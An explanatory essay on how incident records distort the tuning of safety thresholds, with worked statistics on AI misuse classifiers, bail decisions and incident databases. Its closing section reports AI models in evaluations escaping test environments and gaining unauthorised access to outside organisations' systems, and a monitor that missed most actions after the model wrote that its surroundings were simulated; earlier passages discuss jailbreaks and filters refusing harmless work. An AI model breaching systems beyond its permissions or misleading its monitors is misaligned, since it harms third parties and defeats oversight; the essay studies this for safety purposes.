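# Selection effects when safety thresholds are tuned on observed incident data

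## How incident records feed back into safety thresholds

A safety control is any measure that stops or weakens a harmful event, such as a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model, or an inspection that finds worn parts in an aircraft. Many controls have a threshold, an adjustable setting that determines when the control acts. Operators often adjust thresholds in response to incidents, the harmful events that occurred despite the controls. But the events a control prevents don't enter the incident record, so the data used for the next adjustment depend on the previous threshold. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion caused by the way cases enter the data.

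Suppose a company puts a filter in front of an AI model to block requests for help with cyberattacks. A year passes with no recorded harm. Users complain that the filter interrupts ordinary work, and someone proposes loosening it. Whether the year's record supports the proposal depends on why no harm was recorded. Few people may have wanted to misuse the model, many may have tried and been stopped by the filter, or a few may have got through without anyone noticing.

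The complaints in this example are realistic. After Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives (harmless cases that a control stops) while the company refined its classifiers, and that it was working to reduce them as fast as possible. Such errors can make a model much less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of the same model. When refusals counted as failures, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. People can complain when a filter interrupts their harmless work, but those who would have been hurt by a prevented attack never learn of it.

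### One classifier at two cut-offs

Most filters of this kind give each case a score and act when the score passes a cut-off. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at the company Reflection AI. The filter reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text, and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a harm score between 0 and 1. It flags a session when the score crosses the cut-off. The researchers tested two cut-offs on 6,282 sessions. They had chosen the higher one to flag at most 1% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set, and the lower one to flag at most 5%.

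| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged, of 2,828 | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmful sessions missed | about 560 | 168 |
| Harmless sessions flagged, of 3,454 | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, in number | about 34 | about 188 |

A control's recall is the share of truly harmful cases it stops. If every flag leads to a block, recall here is 80.2% at the higher cut-off and 94.1% at the lower one. The lower cut-off catches about 390 more harmful sessions and interrupts about 150 more harmless ones. Raising the cut-off loosens the filter, since fewer sessions then score high enough to trigger it.

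Those figures make the lower cut-off look better than it would be in ordinary traffic, because nearly half of the test sessions were harmful, a far higher share than ordinary traffic contains. Alfano and colleagues also ran their classifier on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which were easier to clear than the harmless sessions in the main test. The higher cut-off flagged 0.09% of them and the lower one 0.56%. Suppose these rates and the recall from the main test applied to a million sessions, of which 1,000 were harmful (an invented figure). The higher cut-off would miss 198 harmful sessions and interrupt about 900 harmless ones, while the lower cut-off would miss 59 and interrupt about 5,600. The lower cut-off would therefore interrupt roughly 34 more harmless sessions for each additional harmful one it stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed session does,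 which the classifier's scores don't measure.

Residual risk is the harm that still occurs with the control in place. In the invented example, it comes from the 198 or 59 sessions that get through.

### Around the loop

The year-old filter from the opening example is part of a seven-step loop. In this section, its operator uses the higher cut-off and receives the same 1,000 harmful sessions in a year.

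1. The underlying hazard is the harm that would occur if the control were absent, here the harm from all 1,000 sessions. It can rise or fall while the threshold stands still, because attackers come, leave and learn.
2. The control stops 802 of the sessions and lets 198 through. Recall in service may be worse than recall in tests: at the higher cut-off, Alfano and colleagues caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions that they had generated synthetically, but only 72.7% of those that came from deployment.
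3. Some of the 198 sessions lead to incidents. Others come to nothing because the attacker lacks skill or another safeguard holds, and a run of such luck makes the threshold look better than it is.
4. Somebody has to detect the incident. An attacker who got useful help from a model has every reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never connect the damage with the model.
5. Staff enter the incident in a record. They may log it under the wrong cause, or a new definition of "incident" may change the count while the harm stays the same.
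6. An analyst turns the record into an estimate of the risk. Here a low count of incidents can pass for a low underlying hazard.
7. Managers choose a new threshold on the strength of the estimate. If they loosen it, the filter will admit sessions that it used to block, and the old record contains no outcomes for those.

The new threshold determines which events can enter next year's record. An error at any step therefore carries into the next round, where it looks like new evidence.

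### The settings that developers tune

Classifier cut-offs are the clearest case in AI, though developers usually start from something other than incidents. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers searched for the cut-offs that caught the largest share of a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to trick a model past its safeguards) while keeping false positives under fixed limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, the limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points. For some later versions, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set the cut-offs so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Both methods start from how many harmless users the developer is willing to turn away. Incident records come in later, when somebody reviews whether that level of refusals is still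 justified.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that fewer harmful requests would slip past. A later Anthropic post describes the margin's size as adjustable and says the classifiers may change in response to feedback and lessons from their real-world behaviour. Anthropic could therefore adjust the margin in response to incidents or an absence of them.

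Access is a second kind of setting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to open the most advanced cyber abilities of its model Astra to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company trained the model so that its refusal boundary can shift in this way. After a year without trouble, an operator could expand the group of trusted users or apply the stricter rules to fewer accounts.

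Developers also decide how much traffic gets a closer look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a classifier that takes little compute and has two thresholds. The distance between them determines what share of cases goes on to a language model that takes more compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues passed about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A person can also do the second check. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which presents a detector of malicious speech, recommends human review for scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Narrowing such a band saves money and reviewers' time, and is an obvious way to cut spending when a reviewer has found nothing for months. Fewer reviews may also mean fewer detected incidents, so this setting can alter the record at two points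 of the loop.

### Thresholds that respond to tests

AI policy also uses the word "threshold" in another sense. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary, and distinguishes several types. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate to it. A training compute threshold concerns the computing power used to train a model. A risk threshold concerns the probability and severity of harm, so it is more closely related to incident records, because the frequency of past incidents can help estimate probability. The 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that different types should serve different purposes.

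Capability thresholds are the usual trigger in frontier safety policies, in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in nine of the twelve policies it compared. Developers test the model and compare the results with the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the use of a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too.

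Such a threshold can take effect before anyone is harmed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By September it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, after experts watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. A low number of incidents that year would not have changed that conclusion.

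The separation is incomplete, though. A safeguard required by a capability threshold has its own cut-off, and OpenAI says it will keep calibrating Astra's protections to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Incidents can also lead to changes in the policy itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a revision of the Preparedness Framework after AI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into an outside company's systems.

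Tests can also inform ordinary cut-offs, mainly through red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. OpenAI reports in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. Cunningham and colleagues put their final system through about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. A successful test attack exposes a failure without harming anyone, so a developer can learn about a control even in a year with no recorded incidents. How much it can learn depends on which attacks the testers think of and have time to try.

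### Justified loosening and drift

A filter that blocks harmless work without improving safety should be loosened. One good reason to loosen a threshold is that the underlying hazard has fallen. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have counted as severe then. Today the same output scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and blocking it would prevent very little.

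The other good reason is that the control has become more precise. Alfano and colleagues compared their specialised classifier with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that they used as a monitor. With both set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, the classifier caught 80.2% of the harmful test sessions and flagged 0.98% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 64.9% and flagged 1.22%. A developer who replaced Kimi K3 with the classifier could stop more harm and interrupt fewer people, which is impossible by moving a single cut-off. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it retrained its biology filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer diversions of biology questions to a weaker model.

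Drift is a sustained movement of a threshold in one direction that neither a change in the underlying hazard nor an improvement in controls justifies. A company may instead decide openly that usefulness matters more to it than before and accept a higher residual risk, and others can dispute that decision on its merits. Drift is harder to dispute because each step comes with a reason, usually that the last step did no visible harm.

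The same feedback loop can change a threshold in three ways. The threshold becomes more permissive if operators loosen it slightly after each period without incidents and the next period is also free of incidents. It becomes stricter if operators tighten it after every incident and nothing later reverses the change. For instance, Anthropic responded to one reported bypass of Fable 5 with a classifier that flags more harmless coding requests, and said it would work to reduce those false positives. The threshold oscillates if operators loosen it during years without incidents, tighten it sharply after an accident, and start loosening it again after a long enough period without another.

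## What a working control removes from the data

Before loosening a threshold after a year with few incidents, an analyst has to work out what the control kept out of the data. Data can be missing in several ways, and a remedy for one often fails for another. In the table below, a "label" is the true outcome of a case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

| Kind of missing data | What the analyst has | Example |
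|---|---|---|
| Censoring | A limit beyond which the value lies | A lamp still burns when a 1,000-hour test ends, so its life exceeds 1,000 hours |
| Truncation | Nothing, because the case never enters the data | A register of fires that cost over $10,000 contains no smaller fires |
| Selective labels | The outcome only of cases that a decision-maker let through | A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them |
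| Suppressed outcome | The case, without the harm that the control prevented | A vaccinated traveller stays healthy who would otherwise have fallen ill |

A blocked request has a selective label. The operator usually keeps its text and score, but never learns what the user would have done with an answer. If the request would have led to harm, it also has a suppressed outcome. An analyst can easily mistake the missing label for evidence of safety. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses Y\* for the true outcome and sets Z to 1 if anyone observes it and 0 if nobody does. The data then contain only the product ZY\*. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, every blocked request gets a 0, and so does every harmless request that went through, so the analyst also needs Z to tell them apart.

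Deterring attackers truncates the data. An attacker who goes elsewhere after hearing that a service filters requests for help with cyberattacks sends nothing the operator could log.

Suppose an inspector replaces a worn bearing after 4,000 hours. In a study of how long bearings last, the bearing's life is censored, since it would have lasted more than 4,000 hours. In a study of accidents, any accident it would have caused is a suppressed outcome. Standard methods for censored lifetimes assume that the reason for removing a part is unrelated to how much longer it would have lasted. Inspectors remove parts because they look close to failure, which statisticians call dependent censoring, so these methods overestimate how long parts last.

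Terminology varies between fields. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict, and gives "selective labels" as a common name for the same problem. Both terms apply to a medical example in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, in which Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors limited life support or another terminal event intervened. Researchers have often labelled all such patients as bad outcomes. Shen and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on those labels largely learns when doctors used to stop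 treatment, and learns much less about who could have recovered.

### One incident count, several hazards

A short formula connects the incident record to the hazard behind it:

I = N(1 − r)hd

I is the expected number of recorded incidents in a period, and N is the number of harmful attempts that reach the control. The control's recall is r, so a share 1 − r of the attempts gets through. An attempt that gets through causes harm with probability h, and somebody notices and records that harm with probability d. The value of d is itself hard to estimate.

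Two services can both have h = 0.3 and d = 0.5 even if one faces many attacks and has an excellent filter, while the other faces few attacks and has a mediocre one.

| | Heavily attacked service | Lightly attacked service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Recall | 99% | 90% |
| Attempts let through | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded incidents to expect | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents if recall falls to 50% | 75 | 7.5 |

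Ten attempts get through at each service. Three of them cause harm and staff record half of those, so each service records 1.5 incidents. Without a filter, the heavily attacked service would suffer 300 harmful events and the lightly attacked one 30, yet their managers would see the same number of incidents and might well loosen their filters by the same amount. If recall then fell to 50% at both, recorded incidents would increase fifty-fold at the heavily attacked service and five-fold at the other.

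A count of 1.5 incidents can't settle the argument over the filter, because the record fits any combination of harmful attempts and filter block rate that lets ten attempts through. For example, the service might receive only ten harmful attempts and the filter might stop none of them. In that case the filter's critics would be right, and removing it would not reduce safety.

By the formula, a small loss of recall causes a larger proportional rise in expected incidents when the control is better. At 99% recall, losing one percentage point doubles expected incidents from 1.5 to 3, while at 90% recall the same loss raises them from 1.5 to 1.65. So the better the control, the less a manager can infer from how a similar change affected a weaker one.

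These projections simplify by holding N, h and d fixed while recall changes. Attackers whom the filter used to deter may return once they hear that it has become easier to pass, which would raise N. But a filter may mostly stop clumsy attempts that would have failed anyway. In that case, h is lower for the newly admitted attempts than for those it already let through, and incidents would rise by less than the table shows.

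### Bail decisions as a test case

Researchers have studied selective labels most closely in American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only released defendants have the chance to miss their court date or commit a new crime. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains why this makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would decide better than the judges. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judges chose whom to release.

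*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the gap using conditional probabilities. Let X be a defendant's recorded characteristics, Y = 1 a bad outcome after release, and D = 1 a decision to release. A court wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of a bad outcome for anyone with those characteristics. A model trained on past cases estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among those whom a judge released.

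Researchers disagree about how much the difference matters. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on the limits of predicting rare violence, argues that re-arrest rates among released defendants measure exactly what a judge needs, the probability of violence given release. That is true if the judge's decision carries no information beyond X. But if judges also respond to something the data omit, such as a threat made in the courtroom, two defendants with identical records can carry different risks, and the one in jail is probably more dangerous. The paper accepts that released defendants are plausibly lower-risk and that the true rate of violence may exceed the observed one. It also cites Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who found that releasing marginal detainees (those near the borderline between jail and release) raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. For someone considering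 moving a threshold, these detainees matter more than the average one, because the move would change how they are treated.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges to avoid guessing the missing outcomes. Courts assign many cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. In a method called contraction, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 releases, whose outcomes are all known, and use the algorithm to find the 100 defendants with the highest predicted risk. They treat those 100 as jailed. This leaves 800 releases, as many as the strict judge made, so the researchers can compare how many defendants in each group of 800 failed to appear in court.

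Contraction works even if judges rely on information missing from the data, because the random assignment makes the two groups comparable. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and develops a more formal approach. It summarises the bail result as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

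Researchers can use the lenient judge's releases to test any policy that jails more people, but not one that releases somebody whom even the lenient judge jailed, because nobody has seen how such a release turns out. For the same reason, past data can support a claim about tightening a safety threshold much more easily than a claim about loosening it.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated how much better bail decisions could be, using the near-random assignment of cases among other strategies. In one simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink too. The "up to" figures are the favourable end of the simulated results. Jailing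 fewer people also means releasing some whom judges had jailed, so the 41.9% depends on estimates of how those people would have behaved if released, which nobody observed.

Judges may know things the algorithm doesn't, so their choices could look like errors only because the data are incomplete. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with methods designed for selectively observed outcomes and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Private information can still matter in particular cases, but few judges in that setting used it well enough to improve on the algorithm.

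### How little the allowed cases imply about the blocked ones

An AI company typically applies one cut-off to all ordinary users, so it has no lenient judge to compare with. It can still put bounds on a result using allowed requests alone, with a method from the economist Charles Manski that assumes nothing about the missing outcomes. The analyst computes the result twice, first with the missing outcomes as favourable as possible and then with them as bad as possible. The true result must lie between the two.

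Suppose a filter blocks 10% of requests, and the operator has established that 0.1% of the allowed ones are harmful. The overall harmful share is

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × harmful share of blocked requests).

Suppose a filter blocks 100,000 of a million requests, and 900 of the requests it allows are harmful. If we don't know how many of the blocked requests were harmful, the total number of harmful requests could be anywhere from 900 to 100,900, or 0.09% to 10.09% of all requests. The filter's recall, the share of harmful requests it blocks, is just as uncertain. It is zero if all the blocked requests were harmless and about 99.1% if all of them were harmful.

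More data on allowed requests would not narrow the interval, because its width equals the share of requests that the filter blocks. With a billion allowed requests, the operator could measure the 0.09% more precisely, but the interval would still be ten percentage points wide. A filter that blocks less leaves a narrower interval. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tried on real traffic flagged 0.05% of it, so the interval there would span only 0.05 percentage points. Even that can be wide compared with the quantity being estimated when harmful requests are very rare.

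Credible assumptions can narrow the range. It seems safe to suppose that blocked requests are at least as likely to be harmful as allowed ones. In the example, this raises the lower end only from 0.09% to 0.10% and leaves the upper end unchanged. An operator who had good reason to think that at most half of the blocked requests were harmful could reduce the upper end to 5.09%. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about the blocked requests, so a report that gives a single figure for the overall hazard should state that assumption.

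A wide range doesn't always prevent a decision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* illustrates this with the rate of violence among defendants. If 3% of defendants would commit violence, a risk tool must be about 32 times as likely to flag a violent defendant as a non-violent one for half of those it flags to be violent. If selection has hidden half of the danger and the real rate is 6%, the required ratio is about 16. Existing tools achieve between 2 and 6, so they fall short at either rate. Liu and colleagues generalize this reasoning. Under certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes construct an algorithm that improves on the current one whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. A safety team can similarly check whether a proposed cut-off still looks sensible at the bad end of the range.

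### Why reweighting fails at a hard cut-off

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving some cases more weight. If a filter let through a random quarter of the requests of a certain type, an analyst could follow up those requests and count each one four times, so that they also represented the blocked three-quarters. In general, the weight is 1/P(D = 1 | X), or one divided by the probability that a case with characteristics X gets through.

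Reweighting fails at a hard cut-off because it requires every type of case to have some chance of being observed, a condition known as overlap or positivity. If a filter blocks every request that scores above 0.80, a request that scores 0.81 has no chance of getting through. Its weight would be one divided by zero, and no allowed request has that score, so there is nothing to apply a weight to.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this condition is rarely reasonable under selective labels, even with perfect records, because the cases that experts most easily judge dangerous never receive a label. Their example is New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants has no data on such people, so its predictions for them are extrapolated from others.

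Some AI systems build the same gap into their own learning. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* that a small predictor that uses little computing power should score possible tasks before a larger model runs them. The larger model runs only the tasks that score above a threshold, and their outcomes update the predictor. A task below the threshold has zero probability of running, so if the predictor wrongly scores a useful task too low, no outcome corrects the mistake at that threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't replace exploration where the predictor is uncertain.

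Reweighting also requires the recorded characteristics to account for everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. But judges who decide on release, and borrowers who decide whether to accept a loan's terms, probably act on private information missing from the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to evaluate an algorithm that allow for such hidden influences.

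The operator of an automatic filter can log everything that went into its score, so a block need not have a hidden reason. This makes the filter's decisions easier to explain than a human judge's, but they provide less information about the cases it blocks. Judges disagree with one another, so similar defendants have different chances of release. A filter with a fixed cut-off treats identical scores identically, so there are no allowed cases with the same score to compare with the blocked ones.

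The operator can still extrapolate from cases just below the cut-off. If 0.5% of requests that score between 0.70 and 0.75 prove harmful, and 1% of those between 0.75 and 0.80, a guess of around 2% for the next band up is defensible. It is less defensible if attackers reword their requests until one passes, because their attempts then collect just below the cut-off and distort the pattern. Extrapolation also becomes less reliable further from the cut-off. Requests that score 0.78 are much better evidence about the effect of moving the cut-off to 0.82 than of moving it to 0.95. To measure the harm rate among blocked requests directly, the operator has to let a few of them through under controlled conditions.

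### What a log of blocked attempts adds

A filter logs the requests it blocks, so the operator can also examine them. This log is most helpful for estimating N. The two services in the earlier example both had 1.5 expected incidents, but one log would contain 990 harmful blocks and the other 90. Any manager who compared the logs would notice that the services face very different numbers of attacks.

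Reading N off a log is harder than the example suggests, because the log shows which sessions the filter flagged, and some of those were harmless. In the invented million sessions used earlier, the higher cut-off flagged 802 harmful sessions and about 900 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to sort these roughly 1,700 sessions, often without knowing whether a question about a software flaw came from an attacker or from someone trying to fix it. The log also omits the attempts that the filter missed, so a change in recall can look like a change in the number of attackers. If attackers found a method that cut the filter's recall at the heavily attacked service from 99% to about 50%, harmful blocks would fall from 990 to about 500, and a manager who watched only the log might conclude that half of the attackers had given up.

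De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert decisions as labels where experts almost always reject a case, on the assumption that such consistency reflects knowledge. They tested the idea on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learned whether a child was later placed outside the home only if they had chosen to investigate. On the real records, adding the experts' confident rejections made no difference to overall performance, probably because staff seldom rejected a referral with high confidence. The researchers then altered the data so that confident rejections were common and correct. A model trained only on investigated referrals now generalised poorly to the rejected ones, which became apparent only when the evaluation included them.

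A filter's verdict needs more caution than an expert's. A filter that always gives the same input the same score is consistent by design, so its consistency isn't evidence that it is accurate. If developers treat every block as a confirmed attack, they will conclude that the filter makes no false positives, whatever its real error rate. An independent reviewer can check the blocks, though reviewers' judgements are estimates too. Shen and colleagues used earlier clinical research in which three to five experts had assessed what would have happened to each uncertain patient under continued treatment, but they did not treat these assessments as observed outcomes. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could differ substantially in their predictions for the uncertain patients, and an evaluation limited to known outcomes would have hidden those differences.

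Even a perfect log omits deterred attempts. If the heavily attacked service had also deterred another 500 attackers, its log would still contain 990 harmful blocks. Those 500 would appear in the log only after the service loosened its filter and they started to try. A projection based on logged attempts would then be too low, and no one could have calculated the size of the error from the log.

There is also an error in the other direction, because many AI models refuse dangerous requests by themselves and might have refused some of the requests that a filter blocked. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that monitors catch a larger share of the harmful requests that the model would refuse than of those it would answer. Suppose the model at the heavily attacked service would have refused 700 of the 990 requests that the filter blocked. Switching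 the filter off would then lead the model to answer 290 more harmful requests, causing 87 additional harmful events at h = 0.3, rather than the 297 implied by assuming that it would answer every blocked request. For the same reason, recall measured over all harmful requests can exceed recall over those the model would answer, and the latter determines how much harm gets through.

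## What low incident counts can and cannot show

The worked examples set d, the chance that somebody notices and records a harm, at 0.5. The true figure can be much lower, because a harm has to pass several stages before an analyst can count it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages on the way into a public database of AI incidents. The examples in the last column are invented.

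| Stage | What has to happen | How a harm can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | An intruder copies a database and leaves no trace |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | A fraud victim never learns that the voice on the phone was synthetic |
| Recording | Someone creates a record, and it survives | A support worker fixes the problem and closes the chat |
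| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | A company settles a complaint in confidence |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | Only a local newspaper covers the case |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | The harm was narrowly avoided, and the database lists only actual harm |

The losses compound at each stage. If 70% of harms pass each stage, about 12% reach the database, and if half pass each stage, fewer than 2% do. A company that keeps its own log can skip some of the later stages, but it still depends on the first three.

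Automated monitoring helps detect incidents but doesn't catch all of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

Companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and were chosen as the most notable and novel. The number of cases in such a report therefore can't measure how much misuse there was. Laws in the European Union and California require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither requires the reports to be made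 public.

Which incidents get recorded depends heavily on a few people and on news coverage. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, one of the two best-known public collections, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit a case after seeing an article about it. The other collection, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses software to group news articles that appear within four days of each other. Later coverage of the same event can be recorded as a new incident, so this database can overcount some events while missing many others.

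The two collections also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's monitor lists potential dangers separately as "hazards". The first contained 1,460 incidents, and the second contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. A count of AI incidents could therefore be 1,460, 9,218 or, with hazards included, 14,530.

### Which harms get through

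A sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer has a good chance of passing every stage. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a fatal collision with an autonomous vehicle, which a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts have a moderate chance. Slow, diffuse harms have the lowest chance, such as those caused by a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

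Deliberate misuse is also hard to count because attackers conceal what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether AI-related cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful, but found the data too weak to classify either trend. Many AI safety filters exist to stop harms like these, so a low public count is especially poor evidence for loosening those filters.

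Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a more specialised collection of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools). They warn that its counts reflect who publishes incidents. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm to someone. Leaving out the largest source, a research website with 75 of those records, raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

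Kumar and colleagues add that "controls that hold are seldom reported". For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how any control performed. An analyst therefore can't use the registry to calculate what share of attacks a control stops.

In the registry, only 8% of records about agents that must ask a person to approve important actions involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. This gap is not strong evidence that approval works, because the two groups' records came from different mixes of sources. Researchers who had reported a vulnerability or staged a demonstration supplied 23 of the 25 records about agents that need approval, and such records rarely involve real harm. They supplied only 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry for this difference, the shares became 41% and 45%.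 The adjusted figure for approval relies on only three records from real use, so it doesn't prove that approval is useless either.

### Why trends in the counts mislead

A database that misses most incidents can still show whether incidents are rising or falling if it misses the same share every year. In practice, a rise in recorded incidents can come from more harm per use, more use, or more reporting.

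Mengesha and colleagues separated these causes in a study of conversations in which American users sought help from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
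| Harms counted from the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated share that were harmful | 60% | 33% |

Entries in the OECD's monitor rose almost tenfold, partly because it lists lawsuits and general articles alongside the original events. In the AI Incident Database, two entries that each summarised harm to many people accounted for nearly all the increase. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose only 1.7-fold while conversations on the subject tripled, so the estimated share that were harmful fell by almost half.

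The estimates also have weaknesses. The researchers applied OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, and the figures for good and bad responses came from especially difficult conversations, so the harmful shares may be too high. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. Still, someone who looked only at the database entries would have seen what looked like a steep rise in danger and might have tightened a threshold for the wrong reason.

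Changes in detection also change incident counts. If a company starts to detect 40% of harms instead of 20%, and the number of harms stays the same, its recorded incidents double. A company that searches thoroughly can therefore look worse than a careless competitor.

### Four intrusions that went unnoticed

In July 2026, Anthropic's count of known incidents rose from zero to three because the company started looking for them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this disclosure prompted the company to review its own tests. The review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet.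 By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

The review had missed a set of transcripts, the logs of what the models did. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

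The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and the April one for about three, although Anthropic had the transcripts all along. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that protect released products, so the incidents show little about how well those safeguards work. But they do show that an incident count can be zero because nobody has looked for incidents.

Better monitors may not find everything. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident that worried the company most. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor evaluated its actions as if that were true. After the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

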